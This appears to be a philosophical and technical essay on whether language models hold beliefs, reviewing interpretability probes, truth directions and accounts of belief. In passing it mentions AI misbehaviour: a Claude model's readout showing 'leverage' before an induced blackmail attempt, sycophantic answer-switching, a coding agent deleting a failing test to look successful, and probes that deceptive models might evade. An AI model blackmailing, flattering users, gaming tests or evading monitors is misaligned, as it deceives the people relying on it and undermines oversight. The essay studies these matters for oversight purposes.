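A useful log would need an open vocabulary and would have to work without a list of roles chosen beforehand. It would also have to distinguish propositions the model accepts from those it merely represents, and remain reliable when the model is deceptive.

| Method | Open vocabulary | Roles not known in advance | Accepted or only represented | Deceptive models |
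|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional probes | No | No | Not distinguished | Mostly accurate in simple tests |
| Activation oracles | Yes | Yes, but answers are unreliable | Can be asked, not verified | Find some secrets and miss many |
| Jacobian lens | Single tokens | Shows no roles | Not distinguished | Gives warning signs, can miss cases |

The problem of acceptance is the hardest to solve with better decoding alone. A thought log should have different entries for "Bob lives in Oslo", "Suppose Bob lives in Oslo" and "Bob falsely claims to live in Oslo". Feng and colleagues' propositional probe would output LivesIn(Bob, Oslo) whenever it detected the two words, because it pairs every city with some name and infers "lives in" from Oslo being a city. The Jacobian lens has a similar problem with goals. "Leverage" was in the readout before Sonnet 4.5 answered, but the model did not attempt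 blackmail until the researchers altered its activations. An overseer who treated every such word as a goal would have raised many false alarms. Researchers could train truth probes to mark which propositions a model accepts, but whether such probes detect acceptance is disputed.

The evidence about deception is also limited to cases that should be relatively easy, because nobody had trained these models to evade the method used to read them. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised bad habit might not pass through the representations their lens reads, because many automatic processes don't. A readout that shows nothing suspicious is therefore much weaker evidence than one that does.

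Only propositional probes output structured propositions, and they have worked on one 13-billion-parameter model with artificial texts. Activation oracles have worked on models of up to 70 billion parameters and on Claude Haiku 3.5, mostly in tests where researchers had implanted a secret or habit. The Jacobian lens has the best evidence from commercial models, including safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

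Chalmers suggests combining a sparse autoencoder, which could supply an open-ended list of concepts, with binding probes that detect which concepts belong together. The binding method would also have to identify the relation, so that "Bob lives in Oslo" and "Bob fled from Oslo" produce different propositions. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS suggest that activations contain some information of this kind, at least for grammatical roles, but the researchers chose those roles in advance.

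## Which accounts of belief require compositional structure?

Of the main philosophical accounts of belief, only the language of thought hypothesis clearly requires sentence-like structure inside the believer. Other representational accounts allow beliefs to take the form of maps, and some accounts define belief entirely by how the believer acts, reasons and feels. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that common sense requires each belief to be separate from the others. Superposed representations can meet this different requirement. Even a perfectly structured representation of a proposition isn't enough for belief, because a system can also suppose, quote or deny what it represents.

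### Sentences in the head

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition of propositional attitudes that Fodor published in 1987. An organism has an attitude towards the proposition that P if and only if it has a mental representation M such that:

1. M means that P, and
2. the organism stands in a certain functional relation to M.

Each attitude has its own functional relation. If Galileo believes that the Earth moves, something in his brain means that the Earth moves and affects his reasoning and behaviour the way beliefs do. If it affected them the way desires do, he would want the Earth to move.

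These two conditions don't mention parts, which Fodor added partly to explain inference. Someone who believes that if it rains it will pour, and then learns that it is raining, will usually conclude that it will pour. If the representation of the conditional contains the representation of "it rains", a mechanism can take this step just by matching the two copies and detaching the rest of the conditional. Fodor concluded that mental representations are sentences in a language of thought. Other philosophers accept his two conditions but deny that the representations are sentences.

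Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, describe a language of thought by six properties:

- Discrete constituents: one can delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact.
- Role-filler independence: "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same agent role and the same John.
- Predicate-argument structure: the representation itself applies a predicate to something, as "John smokes" does.
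- Logical operators, such as "not" and "or".
- Inferential promiscuity: the mind can use the representations in inference automatically and without natural language.
- Abstract content: a symbol can mean "bottle" without specifying a shape or colour.

They don't treat any of these properties as strictly necessary, but they expect them to occur together, and they cite evidence of this from vision, infants, animals and fast intuitive judgement. Lupyan (2023) objects in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that the first, second and fourth properties fit human cognition poorly. If he is right, a theory that required them for belief would risk implying that people lack beliefs.

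Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also claim that tensor products lack role-filler independence because they do not preserve the identity of the original elements. This is partly right, because if the subject and object roles are orthogonal, a weighted sum tuned to cats-as-subject does not respond to cats-as-object. But unbinding recovers the same vector for "cats" from both. Whether tensor products have role-filler independence therefore depends on whether an element must remain visible in the whole or only be recoverable, as in the dispute between Fodor and van Gelder. Recoverability seems to be enough for Fodor's argument from inference, because a mechanism that can unbind "it rains" from the conditional can also compare it with a new belief.

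### Abilities and maps

In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a condition on thought that resembles systematicity. Under this constraint, someone who can think that Bob is tired, and who has the concept of being happy, must also be able to think that Bob is happy. Fodor and Pylyshyn presented systematicity as an empirical fact for a theory to explain, whereas Evans made generality a condition for having thoughts at all. On his view, a creature that could think of no one but Bob as tired would not have the concept of being tired.

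Evans thought that a thought is structured because it exercises several distinct abilities, such as the ability to think about Bob and the ability to think about tiredness. He did not infer that thinkers manipulate inner symbols. He had illustrated the difference that distinct abilities make in a 1981 paper, using a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 sentences. One speaker might understand it through 100 unrelated dispositions, and another through one disposition for each of the 20 words and a way of combining them. Both understand the same sentences, but if they learn an eleventh name, the second immediately understands ten new sentences, while the first has to learn each separately. The generality constraint therefore favours reusable parts of some kind, though they could be superposed constituents as easily as symbols.

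Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that a creature could also think with maps, which have reusable parts without being sentences. However, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that moving a symbol changes its relation to everything else on the map. A map of ten towns shows 45 distances between pairs, and moving one town usually changes nine of them. A creature whose beliefs took the form of such a map would therefore acquire and lose them in groups. An ordinary map also has no simple way to show that Bob lives either north or south of the river, so map-like beliefs could have a more limited range of contents than sentence-like beliefs.

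Chalmers counts map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of places, as generalized propositional attitudes. The content of such a state could be the set of possible worlds in which the map is accurate. On this view, the content of a belief need not have parts that correspond to words.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what a system will do. We assume the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this when they expect a chess computer to protect its queen, even if they know nothing about its program. In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer.

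This seems to make belief a matter of convenience. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. He illustrated this with images of black and white bars that contain random errors. Suppose such an image has 900 dots, so that listing them takes 900 bits. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, then describing the errors takes about

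$$900\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

bits, in addition to a short description of the bars. This is 73 bits for an error rate of 1% and 422 bits for 10%. At 50%, describing the errors takes all 900 bits, and there is no pattern left. By this standard, beliefs are real if attributing them lets us describe and predict behaviour more economically than we otherwise could, even if some of the predictions fail.

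Interpretationism is the more general view that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation attributes to it. Davidson's interpreter has to work from behaviour alone, while Lewis's can use all the physical facts. Both assume that the person being interpreted is largely rational, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire. If Bob opens the left of two boxes, he may want some money and believe it is there, or want to avoid the money and believe it is in the other box. If he saw someone put the money in the left box, the first interpretation is better because it makes his belief fit his evidence.

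Davidson also thought that an interpreter needs a compositional theory of the speaker's language, one that derives the meanings of indefinitely many sentences from a finite number of words and rules. But this structure is part of the interpreter's theory, and nothing in the speaker's brain has to match it.

According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to have certain dispositions. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, these include dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. Someone who believes the Earth is flat, for example, would be surprised by a photograph of it from space. Including thoughts and feelings helps with two problem cases from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: a locked-in patient who has beliefs but can't act on them, and a sycophant who acts as if the president were wise but believes otherwise. In Schwitzgebel's view, people can match the typical profile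 of a belief to different degrees, and how close the match must be to count as believing depends on context.

None of these accounts requires a particular inner structure, because many different mechanisms could produce the same patterns and dispositions. Their supporters can point out that people attributed beliefs successfully for thousands of years without knowing anything about brains.

Inner structure can still be evidence of belief on these accounts. A disposition covers situations that have not arisen, and we can test only a few of them. Knowing a system's inner structure helps us predict what it would do in the others, just as knowing what a rubber band is made of helps us predict how it will stretch. Suppose a system uses the same representation of where Bob lives to address his parcel, guess what language his neighbours speak and estimate how far he is from Ann. Success in two of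 these tasks is then a good reason to expect success in the third, which it would not be if the system had memorised the three answers separately.

One objection is that belief depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that holds perfect conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous list, and many people think this machine would have no beliefs. But we can exclude it by requiring only that a system work out its replies in some general way, which is a much weaker requirement than having a language of thought.

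### Network A

Common sense might set its own conditions on what goes on inside a believer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, treat everyday talk about beliefs and desires as a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. They argue that this theory is committed to propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs and other attitudes have three properties:

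- They are semantically interpretable, so we can say what each one is about and use this in generalisations about people.
- They are functionally discrete, so someone can gain or lose one at a time.
- They are causally active, and one belief can produce an action or inference while another plays no part in it.

For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. The third property is clearest in the case of Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one of them or both.

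Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 sentences as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encode the sentence's subject, and the other eight encode its predicate. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

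Everything the network has learned is in 73 numbers, its weights and biases. Many of these numbers contribute to each answer, and each contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network represents that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether this information played a part in a particular answer. They also trained a second network, Network B, on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and the differences between the two networks were spread widely over the weights. In their view, networks that store the information that dogs have fur share nothing that a theory of networks could describe.

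They conclude that if networks like these turn out to be the best psychological theory of human memory, and not merely a description of how the brain implements some other theory, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston does not exist. They acknowledge that a mistaken theory can be about real things, as Ptolemy's was about real planets, and that deciding whether beliefs are more like planets or phlogiston takes judgement.

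Part of the result comes from how the sentences were encoded. The code for "fur" is 00001111, which is the sum of the codes for "fins" (00001100) and "gills" (00000011), so a hidden unit's input from "fur" always equals the sum of its inputs from "fins" and "gills". At most six of the 16 sentence codes are linearly independent, so no change to a hidden unit's connections can alter its total input for just one of the sentences. The comparison with Network B is also weak evidence, because two networks trained on the same 16 sentences would usually differ throughout as well if they started from different random weights.

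The example shows that compositional structure and propositional modularity are different properties. Network A's input has constituents, with separate groups of units for subject and predicate, but the network does not store its knowledge of each sentence separately. Conversely, a network with one unstructured unit for each belief could have propositional modularity without constituents.

### Can superposed beliefs be discrete?

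Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, but denies that a discrete belief needs a discrete part of the network. She argues that an item can be discrete in one science and have no neat counterpart in the science below it. Her example, the gene for sickle cell anaemia, is a poor one because biochemists know exactly which DNA change causes the disease. A better example comes from one of the objections that Ramsey and colleagues consider. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses and still be able to delete that sentence without affecting any other.

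But each sentence in that computer still has its own addresses, while all the information in Network A shares the same weights. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that any problem comes from this superposition, not from spreading information over many places.

A small example shows that superposition doesn't rule out discreteness either. Let Ann = (1, 1), Bob = (1, −1), Rome = (4, 2), Oslo = (2, 6) and Lima = (6, 0). The dual vectors of Ann and Bob are u<sub>A</sub> = (½, ½) and u<sub>B</sub> = (½, −½). A network can store both of their home cities in four weights:

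$$M=\text{Rome}\otimes u_A+\text{Oslo}\otimes u_B=\begin{bmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying M by Ann gives Rome, and multiplying it by Bob gives Oslo. To move Bob to Lima, we add (Lima − Oslo) ⊗ u<sub>B</sub>:

$$\begin{bmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}2&-2\\-3&3\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}5&-1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

All four weights have changed. The network now gives (6, 0), or Lima, for Bob, but still gives (4, 2), or Rome, for Ann. One item of information has changed without the other, as in Henry's case.

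We can also say which item is active. When the original network answers the question about Bob, it computes

$$M\,\text{Bob}=\text{Rome}\,(u_A\cdot\text{Bob})+\text{Oslo}\,(u_B\cdot\text{Bob})=0\times\text{Rome}+1\times\text{Oslo}$$

All four weights help produce the network's answer about Bob, but the information about Ann does not affect it. The answer would have been the same if the network had stored a different city for her. This case is simpler than Clouseau's, where both beliefs are relevant, but it shows that items stored in the same weights need not all be active together. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, present their own network as a counterexample on this point. Egan reports that the network can gain or lose a single distributed representation.

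Dividing the four weights into two facts correctly predicts what happens after an edit, so the division is not arbitrary. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the discovery of a hidden, functionally discrete encoding would put their argument in serious trouble, but they thought their critics had to show that such an encoding was likely.

Superposed items that someone can edit separately therefore meet the discreteness condition, provided it concerns function rather than physical location. The commonsense notion of belief doesn't specify where in the brain beliefs are, so the functional version seems right. In practice, discreteness will often be a matter of degree. The network above has room for linearly independent representations of only two people, so after a third is added, editing one person's representation would affect the answers about others. A little interference does no harm, because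 ordinary beliefs are not completely independent either. As Egan notes, if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by phone.

The edits to GPT-OSS are limited evidence of discrete beliefs, because they changed single constituents in activations, while propositional modularity is about whole beliefs, including stored ones. To show that a language model has discrete stored beliefs, an edit to its weights would have to change one belief wherever the model uses it, without changing its other beliefs.

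### From constituents to belief

Suppose we find that a model's activation contains the constituents of "Bob lives in Oslo" in the right arrangement. To conclude that the model believes that Bob lives in Oslo, we need several further premises:

1. The activation represents Bob and Oslo, and not just the words "Bob" and "Oslo".
2. The model uses this representation to reason, answer or act.
3. It uses the representation as true.
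4. If we mean a lasting belief, the model keeps the information after the current input.
5. Nothing else is necessary for belief.

The first premise is not trivial, because someone who copies out a sentence in a language they don't understand needs to keep track of the words and their order, but not of what they mean. Causal interventions can support the second premise, and evidence about weights or behaviour over many inputs can support the fourth. Whether the fifth holds depends on the account of belief. Fodor's two conditions might be satisfied by this point in the argument, whereas Schwitzgebel would want to know about a much wider range of dispositions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs and desires require robust dispositions to act as well as internal representations.

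The third premise is the easiest to overlook. The same proposition can occur in a text in several ways:

| Text | How the proposition occurs | Reason to send Bob's parcel to Oslo? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob lives in Oslo. | Asserted | Yes |
| Suppose that Bob lives in Oslo. | Supposed | No |
| Ann's novel begins: "Bob lives in Oslo." | Quoted | No |
| It is false that Bob lives in Oslo. | Denied | No |

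Let P be the TPR of "Bob lives in Oslo". Suppose a system encodes each of the last three texts by binding P to one role and a filler X to another, where X stands for "suppose", "the novel begins" or "it is false". Unbinding P's role then gives

$$(X\otimes r_{\text{operator}}+P\otimes r_{\text{content}})\,u_{\text{content}}=P$$

in all three cases. A perfect decoder for this part would report "Bob lives in Oslo" each time, and replacing Oslo with Lima would work equally well each time.

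Decoding X as well would let us distinguish these texts, but it would not supply the missing premise. We would only have a larger proposition, such as that it is false that Bob lives in Oslo, and the system could be merely supposing that too. A constituent that meant "it is true that" wouldn't help, because we can also suppose that it is true that Bob lives in Oslo.

Acceptance also can't be one more constituent of the proposition for a logical reason that goes back to Gottlob Frege. From "If Bob lives in Oslo, he needs a coat" and "Bob lives in Oslo", we can infer that Bob needs a coat. This inference works only if "Bob lives in Oslo" has the same content in both premises. Only the second premise asserts it, so asserting a proposition can't change its content. The difference between believing and supposing that Bob lives in Oslo must therefore be in how the system uses the representation,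 for example in whether it sends his parcel there.

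## Do language models meet the conditions for belief?

Language models only partly meet the conditions for belief. Probes of a model's activations can often distinguish true statements from false ones. But the directions they find vary with the layer, the task and the instructions, and there is little evidence that models rely on these directions. The most capable models behave more consistently, in that a single inferred degree of belief predicts their answers to many differently worded questions. Whether this is enough for belief depends on which account of belief is right.

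### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. They are looking for an internal mark that labels sentences as true or false and that the model uses in deciding what to write. Suppose a probe finds a direction in a model's activations along which "Lisbon is in Portugal" scores high and "Lisbon is in Spain" scores low. The four conditions would apply to it as follows:

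| Condition | What it requires | Test for the Lisbon direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs | Other well-known cities also score high with the right country and low with the wrong one |
| Coherence | The marks respect logic, cover combinations of sentences and survive rewording | "Lisbon is not in Portugal" scores low, and "Portugal contains Lisbon" scores high |
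| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works for different subjects | The direction also separates true from false statements about numbers or animals |
| Use | The model relies on the marks as it would on beliefs | Lowering the mark makes the model worse at advising a visitor to Lisbon which phrasebook to pack |

All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and none is enough alone. For example, an internal representation that accurately separates true from false test sentences might represent another property that coincides with truth in those sentences, such as being easy to verify online.

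Coherence is also too weak by itself. Burns and colleagues searched for truth directions in 2022 without telling the probe which statements were true, relying mainly on coherence. One part of coherence is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one:

$$p(S)+p(\text{not }S)=1$$

If p satisfies this equation, so does q(S) = 1 − p(S), which treats every truth as a falsehood. Conjunctions can expose the reversal, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. For example, "Lisbon is in Portugal and Oslo is in Spain" is false, so q gives it a probability of 1, but q gives "Lisbon is in Portugal" a probability of 0. Even perfect logical coherence doesn't single out the truth, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a representation of what is true in some other possible world could be just as coherent. We therefore also need conditions such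 as accuracy and use to identify belief.

They accept that many accounts of belief require no such mark. They look for one in language models because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well on them. For example, nobody can pay a model for accurate forecasts. But researchers with access to a model's weights can inspect and edit its activations.

### What happens to "not"

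Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could identify true statements with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found linear truth directions that transferred between some subjects, but the direction sometimes differed between affirmative and negated sentences about the same cities.

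Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined this problem layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the order is always backwards. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored almost 1 on new sentences of the same kind and about 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they did well on both.

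Two numbers are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an activation contains one number for whether the whole sentence is true, and another for whether it would be true without the "not":

| Sentence | Whole sentence | Without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon is in Portugal | +1 | +1 |
| Lisbon is in Spain | −1 | −1 |
| Lisbon is not in Portugal | −1 | +1 |
| Lisbon is not in Spain | +1 | −1 |

The two columns agree on affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those could rely on either. If it relies on the second, it gets every negated sentence wrong. Bürger and colleagues found two such directions in 2024, and Poulis and colleagues show that their relative importance changes with depth. In layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general one about 10%. The two were level in layer 12, and the general one dominated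 in later layers. The early direction may record only that Lisbon and Portugal go together, and the model may work out the effect of "not" later.

A failure on negated sentences therefore doesn't show that a model has no coherent truth direction, since the probe may read from too early a layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also questions the earlier failures, suggesting that they depend more on the model than on the probe. But it counts any score above 0.5 on negated sentences as success, which is a low standard for belief.

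### One truth direction or several?

Some transfer between subjects is impressive. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked Marks and Tegmark's results against a classifier given only the wording of the statements. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish-English translations, while the classifier was 49% accurate, so the wording does not explain this result.

However, probes trained on easier tasks can transfer poorly to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about how many cities in a list of five are in a given country. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. When the question "Is the following correct?" preceded the statement, the directions for simple facts were almost unrelated to those found without the question, although probes trained on arithmetic then transferred better to facts.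 The models all had between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well between definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional truths. But they scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic answers, where the model drops its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a general direction existed, but training on one kind of truth did not find it.

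The sycophancy result is hard to interpret as evidence about belief. If a user with a doctorate in mathematics changed what the model believes, a probe for belief should not flag the new answer as a lie. The probes' success with fiction is a bigger problem for anyone who equates the truth direction with belief. The probes group "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", but someone can accept both without believing that Frodo existed. The direction may mark what is correct in the relevant setting, whether a novel or the real world.

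Even if there were no single truth direction, a more complicated decoder might still satisfy uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein would allow a decoder that uses a different direction for each category of statement, provided it works across a wide range of subjects. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared the truth directions for different categories in fourteen models and found that they had a similar arrangement in every pair of models, with an average agreement of about 0.8.

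Being true is also different from sounding true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. During training, models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true. Testing a model on "Lisbon is in Portugal" can't show which it is following, because the sentence is true and also sounds true.

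The evidence for use is the weakest. Marks and Tegmark tested it by editing the supposed truth marks and checking the model's judgements of true and false, but such judgements are only a small part of what beliefs do. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along different truth directions and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. The specialised directions raised the difference in log-probability by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer only about 5% more likely relative to the incorrect one. The general direction, which did best on uniformity, lowered the difference by 0.07.

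### Testing coherence part by part

If a model's representations have constituents, we can test coherence in more detail, because what a sentence contradicts or implies usually depends on its parts. Replacing "Portugal" with "Spain" in "Lisbon is in Portugal" should change the truth mark from high to low, and then adding "not" should make it high again. Replacing "Portugal" with "Europe" in the original sentence should leave it high. A researcher could make these changes by constituent surgery on the activations and then read the truth mark in a later layer.

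This would be a stricter test than comparing whole sentences. A model could have memorised separate marks for "Lisbon is in Portugal" and "Lisbon is not in Portugal", and they would look coherent. But if one edit for "not" reversed the marks of thousands of sentences, including many that played no part in estimating the edit, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation. McCoy and colleagues showed that edits to constituents can change a model's answers in the expected way, but did not check whether a truth mark changes as well.

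Coherence also applies to the consequences of a changed belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested whether updating one belief in a model also updates the beliefs it entails and leaves unrelated ones alone. After an edit that moves Lisbon to Spain, for example, the model should place people who live in Lisbon in Spain but still place Porto in Portugal. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome failed a similar test, because the model did not mention the tower when the prompt began with Rome.

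### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave activations aside and ask whether one degree of belief can predict a model's answers to many prompts. They studied nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- screening patients for chronic kidney disease
- deciding whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf
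- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Some of the decisions were equivalent but had different framings. Consider a bet that gains 2 points if a player is the werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise. It is worth taking if

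$$2p-(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac13$$

Another prompt told the model to act if the probability was above a third, and another said that missing a werewolf was twice as bad as a false accusation.

Smolin and Wilder gave each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They predicted each decision from it with the formula

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

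where aⱼ = 1 means "yes" to prompt j and logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). A higher z therefore always makes "yes" more likely. If βⱼ is 3 and the model switches at z = 1/3, it accepts the bet 89% of the time when z is 0.5 and 11% of the time when z is 0.2. The simple formula is important because a single number could encode any behaviour if its relation to the answers were unrestricted.

To test the idea, the researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were also accurate for domains and framings the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. For the most capable models, the answer to a single question about probability had over 90% of the predictive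 power of all the other answers combined.

Weaker models were much less predictable. They often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when a decision was posed as a bet. The strongest model showed little of this effect.

The results support behavioural accounts of belief more directly than representational ones. If having a belief means behaving in a pattern that the belief predicts, Smolin and Wilder measured such a pattern. But z is part of their statistical model, and they did not look for it inside the networks. A language model could form one estimate of a patient's risk and use it for all 16 prompts, or it could form a new estimate each time, and z might predict its answers equally well either way. With an open-weight model, one could look for a direction in the activations that tracks z, shift the activations along it, and see whether all 16 answers change together.

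A simple risk calculator could also pass the test by combining a patient's age and blood pressure into one score and comparing it with a different threshold for each prompt. An interpretationist could reply that the calculator has a tiny part of what makes someone a believer, and that language models have more of it because they cover several domains and respond to instructions in ordinary language. Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting behaviour, and they tested only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts.

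### Must beliefs aim at truth?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that successful prediction isn't enough for belief. On their view, a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is a chef when one isn't. Pre-training teaches a model only to predict text, so its representations serve their purpose if they help with prediction, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only this training generally have no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the representations a new purpose and so turn them into beliefs.

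They also argue that a model that aims at truth should have coherent degrees of belief, or credences. Suppose its credence is 0.7 that Lisbon is in Portugal and 0.5 that it is not. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between the credences and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If Lisbon is in Portugal, the score is

$$(1-0.7)^2+(0-0.5)^2=0.34$$

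and if it is not, the score is 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate in both cases. Incoherent credences can always be improved in this way, which gives a truth-seeking model a reason to avoid them.

Hofweber and colleagues measure credence by asking a model whether something is the case and comparing its probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing. If the model agrees with probability 0.72, disagrees with probability 0.08 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. As they note, this doesn't work for a model that lies.

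Herrmann and Levinstein object to arguments that infer a lack of belief from the training objective. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people still track the truth because it is useful, and a model might track it because that helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that truth is then only a means to prediction, which remains the standard. But the same reasoning would seem to make reproduction the standard for human beliefs, so Herrmann and Levinstein's objection has some force. The disagreement matters less for chatbots, because most of them have had further training beyond text prediction. That training may not aim directly at truth either, since human raters can only reward what they take to be true.

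### Stable enough to act on?

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have such dispositions, because a small change in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. Coding agents make and follow long plans, which is some evidence of belief and desire, but users set the agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one.

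One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. We would therefore sometimes attribute different degrees of belief to different instances of the same model, although one instance's answers usually still helped to predict another's. Framing effects disappeared in the strongest model, which also weakens the charge of instability, but neither result concerns long plans.

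*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues more confidently that language agents have beliefs in Fodor's sense, with English as their language of thought. These agents are systems built around a language model that keep their beliefs and plans as English sentences. Those sentences clearly have constituents. A diary also contains sentences, but it doesn't believe them. An agent differs from a diary if it consults its records and acts on them, so the question is again how reliably it does so.

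*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, questions whether there is always a fact about what an agent believes and wants. On interpretationist views, incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain an agent's behavior equally well. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test might believe the test is wrong and want correct code, or believe the code is wrong and want to look successful. The contents of a thought log might then depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we need stricter constraints on interpretation or a different theory of belief.

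Internal evidence could supply some of these constraints. If lowering a truth mark for "the test is wrong" stops the agent from deleting the test, that supports the first interpretation. Some rival interpretations might fit the results of every such experiment. But Quine and Davidson first raised this problem about people, so it is no special reason to deny that machines have beliefs.

### Whose belief is it?

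Some sceptics think a language model only simulates people who have beliefs. If a prompt introduces someone who thinks Lisbon is in Spain, the model can write convincing speech for that person. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that attributing beliefs to models can help predict what they do, but warns that their beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

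A defender of model beliefs can reply that simulating someone well requires information about the world as well as about what that person thinks. Feng and colleagues' probes could still decode who lived where when an instruction made the model answer falsely. But Ying and colleagues cite 2025 work by Long and colleagues in which probes decoded the deceptive answer instead of the true one when the model was instructed to deceive. So it is uncertain how often a model keeps a view of its own while playing a role.

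Models also have to represent beliefs they don't share. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct to estimate how likely a particular agent is to hold a belief. Suppose Carla fills a cup with coffee and leaves, and Bob then replaces the coffee with tea. A probe for Carla's belief should detect "the cup contains coffee", and a probe for the facts of the story should detect "the cup contains tea". Successfully detecting Carla's belief provides no evidence about whether the model itself believes the cup contains coffee.

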